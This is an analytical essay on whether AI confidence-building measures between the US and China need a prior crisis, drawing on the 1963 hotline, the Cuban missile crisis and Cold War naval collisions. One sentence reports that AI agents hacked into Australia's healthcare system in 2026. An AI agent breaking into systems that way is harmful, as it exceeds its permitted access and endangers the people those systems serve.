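# Do AI confidence-building measures need a crisis first? AI compared with the Cuban missile crisis, naval incidents and other precedents

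## What confidence-building measures are, and the claim that they need a crisis

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step rival states take to lower the risk of unintended conflict by sharing information, communicating or following rules of conduct, without limiting their weapons or technology. Several of the best-known CBMs followed dangerous incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, a permanent direct link between governments for emergencies, in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. In 1972 they agreed on rules for their warships after years of collisions at sea. Researchers have been proposing similar measures for artificial intelligence since at least 2021, but governments have adopted few of them. One proposed explanation is that AI has had no event like the missile crisis. That may be right, but it depends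 on a general claim about how crises lead to agreements, which people seldom state explicitly and which can be made in much stronger or weaker forms.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Governments practised confidence-building well before it had a name. *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek, 1998) traces it to the European custom of inviting foreign observers to military exercises, which predates the First World War. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the name entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement among 35 states.

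Some CBMs let rivals talk quickly, as the hotline does. Others involve giving neighbours notice of acts they could misread. Under the Helsinki document, a state announced any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, so that the army across the border would recognise the tank columns as part of a drill. A third kind sets rules of conduct for forces that meet regularly. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set procedures meant to stop American and Soviet crews from harassing each other's ships, for instance by staging mock attacks. All these measures are meant to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens because one side mistakes an accident or a routine act for a hostile one.

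Arms control is an agreement that limits what states may build, hold or use. Under a CBM, a government announces that its 25,000 soldiers are on the move, whereas under arms control it might agree not to have them. *Avoiding war in the nuclear age* makes a similar distinction, in which arms control covers the number and type of weapons and CBMs cover how, when, where and why armed forces act. In practice the distinction is not always kept. *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), includes limits on the number of weapons in use among its "constraint" measures, although such limits are arms control by the definition above.

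The difference matters because CBMs are supposed to be politically easy. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, argues that they are easier to negotiate than arms control and that the first steps take only modest political capital, since prudent leaders want to avoid an accidental war whatever their other disputes. Writers on AI rely on the same reasoning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that the time for AI arms control may not have come and recommends CBMs in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far stricter agreement, but its hypothetical path to one also begins with transparency and confidence-building between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for telling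 each other about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a CBM because it would not restrain either country's AI work and came with no means of enforcement or verification.

These steps carry risks, which is part of why states might need a crisis before taking them. Openness gives away information, and it can also mislead. Darilek reports an early objection to the Helsinki measures, that a state could announce an exercise, even invite observers, and use the exercise to prepare a surprise attack. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland's borders to intimidate Polish reformers, and the duty to give notice did not prevent this. A government therefore has to weigh the danger of being misunderstood against the danger of being fooled. A crisis plausibly changes how it weighs them, by making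 the danger of being misunderstood vivid.

### What researchers have proposed for AI

One catalog of these measures is *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab ran that year. It lists crisis hotlines, which a state could use to explain whether a person or a machine was behind an alarming act; shared incident reports; system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and safety test results; watermarks and provenance records, which mark content as AI-made; joint red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses; table-top exercises, which simulate an emergency; and shared datasets and evaluations. Puscas adds talks between armed forces about their doctrines and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S.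 and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests that the two countries could notify each other of major training runs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement on naval incidents.

Only some of the measures in such a catalog help show whether confidence-building needs a crisis. AI companies can publish system cards without a rival government's consent, and were already doing so when the workshop met. The hotline and the sharing of incidents between states are the real test because they do need that consent. They also raised the most unresolved questions at the workshop. Participants could not settle which model behaviours would count as an incident, what would induce anyone to report one, or how to ensure that reports were accurate. Shoker and colleagues also recall that in February 2023, after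 a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defence secretary, so setting up a hotline does not guarantee that it will be used.

### Near-misses, focusing events and policy windows

A near-miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives an example from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If he had trusted the system, nuclear war could easily have resulted.

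But governments don't act on a danger they never hear about. A false alarm could come as close to disaster as any in history and still change nothing if the officers on duty kept it to themselves. Policy scholars call an event that does draw attention a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later tightened its definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland, a co-author of the paper, says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

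DeLeo and colleagues applied the definition to COVID-19 and concluded that the pandemic did not meet it, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts and was not confined to one place. Yet it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the news media. People usually notice slow problems like this through indicators, meaning statistics that worsen over time. Much of the bad news about AI also comes from indicators, such as rising scores on tests of hacking ability or growing databases of incidents. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that the line between indicators and sudden events is blurred, since indicators that accumulate fast enough can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster does.

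A policy window is a short period in which an existing proposal can pass because attention and politics favour it. Kingdon explained these windows in terms of three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, solutions that somebody has already worked out, and politics, including the public mood and who holds office. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) stresses that the streams flow independently, so a good solution may go years without being linked to the problem it could solve. A window opens when someone manages to join all three streams.

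Research on policy windows does not support a strong link between crises and agreement on CBMs. Kingdon held that worsening indicators can open a window as well as a sudden event can, so on his account a crisis is not required. A sudden event also does not guarantee a policy change. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, writes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings repeatedly capture attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which one-off events tended not to open windows, while repeated experience of the same problem did. That finding fits the years of naval collisions better than the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis of October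 1962.

This theory should be applied to CBMs with some caution because it comes from the study of domestic politics. Kingdon based it on interviews about American health care and transportation, and most later applications concern disasters such as floods, wildfires and hurricanes. A CBM between rivals needs a window in both countries at once, and one government may see an event as a warning while the other sees the same event as a humiliation.

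The theory does help explain the position of AI. Its stream of solutions has held plenty of proposals for some time. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out possible CBMs for military AI. Later, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* called for a standing US-China channel for AI incidents in national security, and Tsinghua CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a proposal for CBMs on AI-enabled cyber incidents. A shortage of ideas therefore cannot have held governments back. People who say that AI needs a crisis are in effect saying that the other two streams will not move without one.

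### The comparison with 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual evidence for the claim that confidence-building measures need a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* gives the simplest account: messages between the two leaders took 11 hours to get through, the delay risked catastrophe, and so they set up the hotline immediately afterwards. CNAS, in its paper on AI, likewise dates much of the superpowers' willingness to negotiate from the crisis, which showed them that escalation was a real risk.

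Yet several writers who compare AI to 1962 do so to argue against waiting for a crisis. Ruhl, the clearest of them, accepts that the hotline came out of the missile crisis but writes, "We can't afford to wait for the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis." AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues for US-China guardrails under a heading about avoiding an AI Cuban missile crisis or an AI Chernobyl. In *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Channel 4 News journalist Kennedy (2026) reported in September 2026 that many people were drawing the parallel, just after Australia had disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked into its healthcare system. One of the experts she interviewed wanted a channel to keep small incidents like this from escalating. In *mikko's shortform*, a speculative forum post, mikko imagines an AI breakthrough causing the next such crisis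 and identifies a real difference from 1962, which is that rivals would find it much harder to verify that a laboratory had stopped work than that missiles had left Cuba.

So 1962 serves both as an explanation of how cooperation came about and as a picture of what cooperation should prevent. The two uses sit together comfortably only if the link between crisis and measure is fairly loose. It could take any of these forms:

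- **A crisis is necessary.** Without one, rival states do not agree on a CBM. If M stands for a measure and C for a crisis, P(M | no C) = 0, that is, the probability of a measure without a crisis is zero.
- **A crisis is sufficient.** Once rivals have been frightened badly enough, a measure follows: P(M | C) = 1.
- **A crisis only hastens a measure.** States can reach agreement without one, but a crisis makes agreement likelier within a given time: P(M | C) > P(M | no C).

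If the first version is true, Ruhl's plea is hopeless, because governments will not act until the event he wants to prevent has happened. If the second is true, waiting is a workable but horrible plan, because a crisis will lead to a measure as long as everyone survives it. If the third is true, it makes sense both to press for a measure now and to have a draft ready in case a crisis comes. One clear case of a measure without a crisis refutes the first version, and one clear case of a crisis without a measure refutes the second. The third is a claim about rates and timing, so no single case refutes it, and testing it requires a comparison across many cases.

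Ruhl hints at another effect that none of the three captures. He credits the missile crisis with building a shared culture of crisis communication between Washington and Moscow, but finds no such culture between Washington and Beijing. A crisis may matter more for getting states to answer a hotline than for getting them to agree to set one up.

### Four boxes to fill

Cases can fall into four boxes, according to whether a crisis came first and whether a measure followed.

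| | A working measure followed | No working measure followed |
|---|---|---|
| **A crisis came first** | The 1963 hotline. Fits all three versions, so it cannot decide between them. | War scares and accidents that left nothing behind. One clear case refutes "sufficient". |
| **No crisis came first** | A candidate is the Helsinki measures of 1975, which neutral and nonaligned states championed. One clear case refutes "necessary". | Proposals that nobody adopted in quiet times. Shows how often measures fail anyway. |

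Most discussion of AI and the Cold War stays in the top left-hand box, which holds the measures adopted after a crisis. An invented example shows the problem with this. Suppose somebody proposes a CBM to two rival governments on 100 occasions, 20 after a crisis and 80 in calm. If the governments adopt five of the first group and 20 of the second, the success rate is 25% in both, and the crises made no difference. If they instead adopt only two of the 80 calm proposals, the success rate in calm falls to 2.5%, and a crisis makes adoption ten times as likely. Anyone who collects only the agreements that followed a crisis will find the same five in either case, and needs the other three boxes to tell which case is real.

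The worst mistake in filling the boxes is to call an event a crisis because an agreement came after it, which makes the "sufficient" version of the claim true by definition. Birkland admits a related difficulty in his own theory, that one can tell how focal an event was only from its effects. Researchers should judge an event by how dangerous it was and how many people in power knew of it, and only then look at the outcome. They also need a time limit, because the Cold War had so many scares that some crisis preceded every agreement. Birkland looks for effects within two years, which is reasonable for a single event but too short for a problem that builds up gradually.

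Deciding what belongs in the right-hand column is difficult because a signed agreement may not be carried out. North and South Korea negotiated what Krepon calls an extremely ambitious set of CBMs and then carried it out poorly. It seems fairer to count an agreement that stays on paper as a failure and put it in this column. Limiting the bottom right-hand box to measures that somebody proposed keeps it manageable. Otherwise it could include every day on which two rivals failed to agree on something.

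Most of the AI proposals of the early 2020s belong in that last box, but not all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counts the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries endorsed, as an existing CBM. It also cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. No AI disaster preceded either one. The September 2026 channel is harder to place, because that depends on whether the AI incidents of the preceding months were serious enough to count as a crisis.

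## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 hotline

The idea of a hotline between Washington and Moscow predated the Cuban missile crisis. Private citizens and officials had been asking for one for years, and by the summer of 1962 both governments had formally proposed better communications between their leaders. But they agreed on the hotline less than eight months after the crisis ended, which suggests that the crisis played some part. To understand that part, we need to know why the proposal had stalled and what went wrong with the messages of October 1962.

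### The idea before October 1962

Peter George's 1958 thriller *Red Alert*, later the basis of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, describes how easily somebody could start a nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and nuclear strategist, credited the novel with making governments more aware of the value of direct contact between the superpowers. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the mass-circulation American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to set up a telephone line to prevent an accidental war. The line would be open day and night, with interpreters standing by. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990), thousands of readers wrote letters supporting the campaign. Gorkin also appealed in person to Khrushchev, John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, and all three publicly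 supported the idea.

The proposal also circulated inside the government. Schelling, who was working for the Defense Department in 1961, took it to Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department. Owen persuaded Gerard Smith, the head of the planning staff, who became a strong advocate.

Others opposed it. Thacher reports that some State Department officials feared the president would talk to the Soviet leader behind their backs. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group, ran a letter-writing campaign of its own. Even after the administration accepted the idea, its supporters struggled to get the bureaucracy to treat it as a priority.

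Some of the doubts went beyond bureaucratic rivalry. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link*, a secret memo from April 1961, is fairly balanced. The agency thought a telephone link would help most if a single missile or bomber escaped control. The government responsible could warn the other side, which would probably believe the warning because an attacker would be unlikely to start a war with one weapon and announce it. The threatened side could then put its forces on alert instead of striking first in panic.

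The analysts were less hopeful about an ordinary political crisis. Governments in a confrontation often deliberately keep their intentions vague, and neither superpower was likely to give up bluffing. A leader with a telephone could demand explanations that the other did not want to give, so the link might increase misunderstanding. They expected Khrushchev to like the prestige of the link, and perhaps to call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union. They also expected trouble with allies. China already resented Soviet dealings with Washington, and the French and West German leaders would suspect the superpowers of settling matters that belonged to NATO.

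Diplomats still took up the idea in the Geneva disarmament negotiations, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the State Department's account of the talks. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its outline of a disarmament treaty. On 16 July the Soviet Union added improved communications between heads of government to its own draft. But the Soviet provision was part of a programme for general and complete disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. This made a cheap and fairly uncontroversial measure depend on an agreement that nobody expected soon.

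The White House was not pushing for it either. A week after the Soviet amendment, a reporter asked the president whether he was making progress on a direct telephone line for emergencies. Kennedy (1962) replied in *The President's News Conference* that he had not done that, and that communications were not the problem at present. "We understand each other, but we differ," he said. About twelve weeks later, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

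### How messages travelled during the crisis

Kennedy responded to the missiles with a naval blockade of Cuba. As Soviet ships approached the blockade, he and Khrushchev negotiated largely by letter, through their embassies. The State Department did not have a direct line even to its own embassy in Moscow. *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, a digest of press reports from July 1962, explains that the department relied mostly on commercial cable and radio. Officials seldom used the telephone because anybody could listen in, whereas they could send a cable in code.

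On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter that offered a way out of the crisis. He proposed in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) that Soviet ships bound for Cuba would carry no weapons and that the United States would promise not to invade the island. He wrote that the need for Soviet military specialists there would then disappear. The State Department's copy is marked with three times, which let readers follow the letter from Moscow to Washington, where it was seven hours earlier.

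| Stage | Moscow time | Washington time |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger delivers the letter to the US embassy in Moscow | 4:43 p.m. | 9:43 a.m. |
| Time on the embassy's telegram, which contains its translation | 7 p.m. | noon |
| The State Department passes the text to the White House | 4:15 a.m. (27 October) | 9:15 p.m. |

The message took about eleven and a half hours to arrive, which is where the figures of 11 and "nearly 12" hours in popular accounts come from. If the embassy had finished its translation by 7 p.m., translation took only a little over two hours of that. The other nine and a quarter went on coding the text, sending it over commercial circuits, decoding it and getting it to the president.

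This letter was unusually slow, but even other official messages typically took about six hours, and Time magazine reported the following spring that some exchanges had taken as long as seven. Both sides looked for faster routes and at times sent messages through television correspondents.

On 27 October, before Washington had answered Khrushchev's first letter, a second arrived with a harder condition, that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes Kennedy and his advisers facing two contradictory letters and having to base decisions on guesses about Moscow's intentions. That evening Kennedy replied to the friendlier letter. According to *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), the White House gave the text to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. The next day Khrushchev announced over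 the radio that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, wrote that he was responding to the broadcast at once, even though the official text had not yet reached him.

The leaders had no channel that was both fast and private, a problem that engineers could fix. Private messages were slow. Broadcasting an offer saved hours, but it also made the offer public, and a leader cannot easily drop a demand made in front of the world.

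Slow messages were only part of the problem. Khrushchev's two letters contradicted each other because he had changed his terms, and a faster link would have delivered both sooner without reconciling them. It might have let Kennedy answer the first before the second was written, or ask which one counted, though nobody can know what would have followed. Kennedy's remark in July also holds up better than it first appears to. The superpowers came into conflict over Cuba because the Soviet Union had put missiles there and the United States would not tolerate it, and poor communications then made the conflict more dangerous.

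### From working paper to agreement

On 12 December 1962, less than seven weeks after the crisis ended, the United States submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva. "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication" warned that during a crisis a government could easily see hostile intent in an accident or an unauthorised act and respond too quickly and too strongly. It proposed several measures, including a communications link between major capitals, to be reserved for emergencies because routine traffic would make it less effective.

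The paper also dealt with the obstacle that had blocked progress in the summer by arguing that governments could adopt the measures either as a group or separately, so the link no longer had to wait for a disarmament treaty. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link on those terms. Miller notes that the acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. His source is the memoir of Mason Willrich, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators.

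The two sides then moved quickly. Thacher counts nineteen sessions between 6 May and 20 June, when the delegations signed a memorandum of understanding. The White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". Thacher and Miller call it the first bilateral arms control agreement between the superpowers, although it limited no weapons and was a CBM in the sense used here. The link opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the crisis.

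### What the two governments built

The hotline consisted of teleprinters, machines that print text typed at the other end of a line, and was never a red telephone. The main circuit ran about 4,800 miles from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, using the first transatlantic telephone cable. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, served as a backup and carried the operators' own service messages. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, not the president's office.

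The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), is short and mostly technical. It reserves the link for "time of emergency" without defining the term, and it obliges each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side would translate. Each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters and a year's spare parts.

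Both sides wanted to encrypt the messages, but neither wanted to show the other its best cipher machines. They settled on equipment made in Norway that combined each message with a random key on paper tape, which let them encrypt the hotline without revealing anything sensitive about how they protected their other communications. Each country prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

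Gorkin had campaigned for a telephone, but the negotiators chose text for several reasons. Speech is spontaneous, and an interpreter under pressure can get it wrong. Text gives a leader time to have a message translated properly and to consult advisers, and it leaves a record of the exact words. Time reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) notes that telephone calls were also hard to protect from eavesdroppers. Text partly met the earlier objections too, because State Department officials would have a chance to see a message before the president answered it, and a leader could not force his rival to reply instantly.

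The teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute. A letter of 3,000 words, roughly the length of Khrushchev's on 26 October, would have taken about 45 minutes to send. With the same two hours or so for translation, Kennedy could have read it within three hours instead of eleven and a half. Three hours would still have been too long in the case that had most worried the early advocates, a missile already in flight. The two sides would then have to rely on a very short message, and the American operators later had instructions to telephone the gist of any such warning to the White House before finishing the translation.

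The hotline was more fragile than its reputation suggests. The first American test message used every letter and numeral ("The quick brown fox..."). The Soviet operators sent a description of a Moscow sunset, which the Americans could not decipher until both ends had adjusted their machines. Thacher collects press reports of later breaks. A Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable in April 1965, a manhole fire in Maryland knocked out a circuit a month later, and a thief reportedly stole twenty feet of the cable without knowing what it was. The operators tested the line every hour, so they found out about such breaks quickly.

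### The first serious use

The Americans sent Moscow some information over the link after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but the two governments first used it in an international crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. According to Miller, they exchanged twenty messages, and President Lyndon Johnson used his to try to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire and was trying to restrain Israel.

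The State Department cites this as proof of the link's worth, because Washington used it to prevent a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Miller gives a less favourable account, in which neither side used the hotline during the weeks of rising tension before the war. On 10 June Kosygin used it to tell Johnson he was wrong about the end of Israeli operations in Syria. Kosygin then threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show resolve. The danger passed, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

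This is close to what CIA analysts had predicted in 1961, when they warned that a direct link could be used to apply pressure. Still, a fast, clearly worded threat is arguably safer than one that a government has to infer from troop movements. Simon and Simon, in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline*, argue that the link gives leaders a chance to trust each other temporarily during a crisis. But Miller cites other work of theirs, which found that while the leaders were exchanging hotline messages in the same episode, neither took account of an important meeting between diplomats, because news of it was moving through the slower, ordinary channels.

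The events of 1967 show that both governments were willing to use the hotline, but not that it prevented a war. Later links between Washington and Beijing have shown that this willingness cannot be taken for granted. Thacher, writing at the US Army War College, concludes that hotlines have deterred war, but his evidence is mainly that the superpowers used theirs repeatedly and kept paying to improve it. This is good evidence that they valued it, but showing that it prevented wars would require knowing how the same crises would have gone without it.

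### What the crisis contributed

Even if the crisis did not supply the idea for the hotline, it seems to have exposed a specific fault and created the political will to act on an existing proposal. The evidence for these two effects differs in kind.

Before October 1962, advocates of a hotline had mostly worried about accidents, such as a stray bomber or a false alarm. The crisis showed a different weakness: two leaders who both wanted to avoid war could not bargain in private fast enough to keep up with events. Kennedy had said in July that communications were not the problem. By December his government was telling the other delegations in Geneva that communication failures could cause a war, and its own letters were embarrassing evidence of the danger.

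The clearest sign of a change in political will is that Moscow stopped tying the link to general disarmament, a condition it held in July 1962 and had dropped by April 1963. But Washington moved too. It had also put the link inside a disarmament treaty in April 1962, and its December paper explicitly offered the measures one by one. The Soviet Union may already have been more willing to accept a separate agreement than anyone had realised, since nobody seems to have pressed it hard on the point before the crisis. The crisis at least opened a policy window for a proposal that both governments had largely drafted.

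The December paper also offers a rough test of whether fear alone produced the hotline. It proposed several measures after the crisis, and the hotline, which fixed a fault the crisis had exposed, was the only one that the two governments turned into an agreement in 1963. Earlier American lists of measures to reduce the risk of war had included advance notice of manoeuvres and observation posts at air bases and transport centres. If fear alone had been enough, one might expect the governments to have agreed to some of those too.

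A less flattering explanation is that the link required the fewest concessions of any item on the list. It put no foreign observers on Soviet soil and revealed no military secrets, and either side could ignore it. Such a measure would be the first to pass whether or not it matched the crisis. The two explanations are hard to separate because the link was both the best match for the crisis and the easiest measure to accept.

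France set up a hotline with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, without another crisis on the scale of Cuba. Neither was a rival of equal weight to the United States, and both had the American example to copy, so their agreements are weak evidence of how hard the first one would have been without Cuba. They do suggest that once one pair of states has shown that such a link works, others need much less persuading. Even so, Miller quotes Schelling in 1984 complaining that the hotline had not led to a wave of further preparations for calming crises.

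### Did the leaders learn?

Journalists tend to explain the change of will psychologically. According to DW's *Ukraine war*, the narrow escape so shook the two governments that they began looking for ways to build confidence. Political scientists have tried to make this explanation more precise, but they disagree about what kind of learning occurred, and even whether to call it learning.

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of learning in a 1987 article on nuclear learning. In simple learning, people find better means to the goals they already have, while in complex learning they rethink the goals themselves. He argued that American and Soviet leaders had come to share some knowledge about nuclear danger, and that this made limited security agreements possible even though the states remained rivals. The hotline looks like simple learning, because both governments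 already wanted to avoid an unintended war and it gave them a better way to do so. Neither had to think better of the other to install a teleprinter, which may be why the agreement took only months.

Michael Cohen puts more weight on fear. In his 2017 book *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, he argues that leaders with new nuclear weapons tend to be aggressive at first and become more cautious after a crisis in which they personally feared imminent nuclear war. One of his main cases is Khrushchev, who had challenged the West over Berlin before he sent missiles to Cuba. The theory would account for the surprise in Washington in April 1963, since an official who judged Khrushchev by his earlier conduct would not have expected him to agree. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October also suggests fear. He compared the crisis to a knot that the two leaders might pull so tight that even the one who had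 tied it could not undo it. But he was bargaining, and telling an opponent that you are both close to disaster is also a way to get concessions.

Critics object that this kind of explanation often infers the lesson from the policy. Jack Levy pointed out in a 1994 review of research on learning in foreign policy that leaders can change their beliefs without changing policy, and that policies can change for reasons unrelated to any lesson. Leaders also choose lessons from history that suit what they already want to do. The hotline is open to this criticism. The testimony that the crisis changed Soviet minds comes from an American official, so it is evidence of what Washington believed about Moscow. Kennedy is also a difficult case, because he had publicly supported instant communications with the Soviet Union when Gorkin was campaigning for them. The crisis may have reminded him of something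 he already believed.

A frightened government can also draw different lessons from a crisis. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its long-range nuclear missile force in the years after Cuba, which suggests that some people in Moscow concluded they had lost because they were weaker. A government that draws this lesson can still want a hotline.

Cohen's theory also raises the question of how long such lessons last, because the fear he describes belongs to individual leaders. Kennedy died less than three months after the link opened, and Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Johnson and Kosygin, who exchanged the 1967 messages, had been their deputies during the crisis and had not carried the final responsibility. However much of that fear they remembered, they had inherited a working line that crews tested every hour.

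## Naval collisions and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union took much longer to agree on rules for their navies than to agree on the hotline, and no single crisis pushed them into it. Their crews harassed each other at sea for more than two decades, but none of these encounters brought the two countries as close to war as the Cuban missile crisis did. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted two and a half years later, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

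### How the two navies harassed each other

For about twenty years after the Second World War, most incidents happened close to the Soviet mainland, because the Soviet navy seldom went far from it. Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, commanded the destroyer USS Dewey in one such incident, with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". The historian David Winkler quotes him in a paper on the agreement's origins in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

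In the mid-1960s the Soviet fleet, expanding rapidly under Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, began to challenge the Americans on every ocean. The Vietnam War brought the two navies into even closer contact, as Moss notes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. By 1970 the Soviet Union could hold an exercise with 200 warships deployed around the world. Western officials disagreed about the fleet's strength. In 1969 Britain's defence minister boasted that Soviet ships would be sunk within minutes, but in March 1971 Zumwalt told a Senate committee that the United States would lose a conventional naval war against the Soviet fleet.

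Soviet crews harassed American carrier groups while the carriers launched aircraft or took on supplies. They aimed weapons at the American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights to blind the officers on the bridge and steered dangerously close. American pilots flew low over Soviet warships and freighters. Both sides also practised shouldering, in which one ship pushes against another to make it turn away. Zumwalt later admitted that "it took two to play the game", although official American statements always blamed the Russians.

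Much of this was deliberate. Crews approached other ships to collect intelligence, and those ships tried to block them. Winkler adds that Moscow used harassment to show non-aligned countries that it could defy Western sea power, and to express displeasure at Western ships near its coasts. A navy that benefits from risky behaviour has a reason to tolerate some collisions.

### The USS Walker collisions

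The American public became aware of the problem in May 1967, when the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet destroyers in two days. The Walker was helping to screen the aircraft carrier USS Hornet during an exercise in the Sea of Japan. Her crew had done similar work the previous summer, under orders to shoulder away a Soviet destroyer shadowing an allied group, and Moscow had protested then too.

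Accounts of the collisions differ on which ships were involved. American sources, including the navy, have long identified the first Soviet destroyer as the Besslednyi. Streifer and Sabitov (2020) argue in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* that it was the Veskii, whose former captain, Anatoly Sobolev, published his recollections in 2005. The Besslednyi had carried the hull number 022 when she met the Walker in 1966, and the Veskii seems to have carried the same number a year later, so an American press officer could easily have confused them.

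Sobolev recalled that intelligence officers had come aboard his ship and wanted photographs of a new American escort, the USS Davidson. To get them, he had to approach within 200 to 300 metres. He said the Walker then ran her side against his ship's at about 28 knots, and an antenna bracket from the American ship fell onto his deck. The next day the Walker collided with another destroyer, the Gordyi, and left two holes in her. Sobolev said this second collision happened in the morning, but Gorshkov had told the newspaper *Izvestia* at the time that it happened at 5:33 p.m.

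Each government blamed the other. Gorshkov argued that the Walker's crew must have intended to collide, because they had already lowered fenders, the bumpers that protect a ship's side. The US Navy's investigation blamed the Soviet ships for both collisions and cleared the Walker's captain completely. The fenders don't prove intent, since a crew expecting to shoulder another ship would sensibly lower them even if they didn't mean to hit it. The American finding may also be unreliable, because the navy was investigating its own captain. If Sobolev's memory is right, one captain had orders to come close and the other had orders to keep him away, so a collision was likely even if neither wanted one.

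The collisions made front pages in the United States, and the State Department summoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington to hear a protest. Officials there were unsure what had happened. Some thought a Soviet captain with general orders to harass the Americans had misjudged the distance, while others suspected a protest against the Vietnam War or revenge for American buzzing. The reaction in Congress was more aggressive. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. The real danger in the collisions was that politicians on one side would respond to minor damage with gunfire.

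President Lyndon Johnson's administration chose to propose talks on "safety on the sea" instead, but not until eleven months later.

### From proposal to signature

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10–11 May 1967 | The Walker collides with two Soviet destroyers |
| 16 April 1968 | The United States proposes talks |
| 10 November 1970 | The Soviet Union accepts |
| 26 May 1971 | President Richard Nixon issues his decision on the talks |
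| Mid-October 1971 | First round, in Moscow |
| May 1972 | Second round, in Washington |
| 25 May 1972 | The two sides sign the agreement in Moscow, and it enters into force |
| 22 May 1973 | They sign a protocol on non-military ships |

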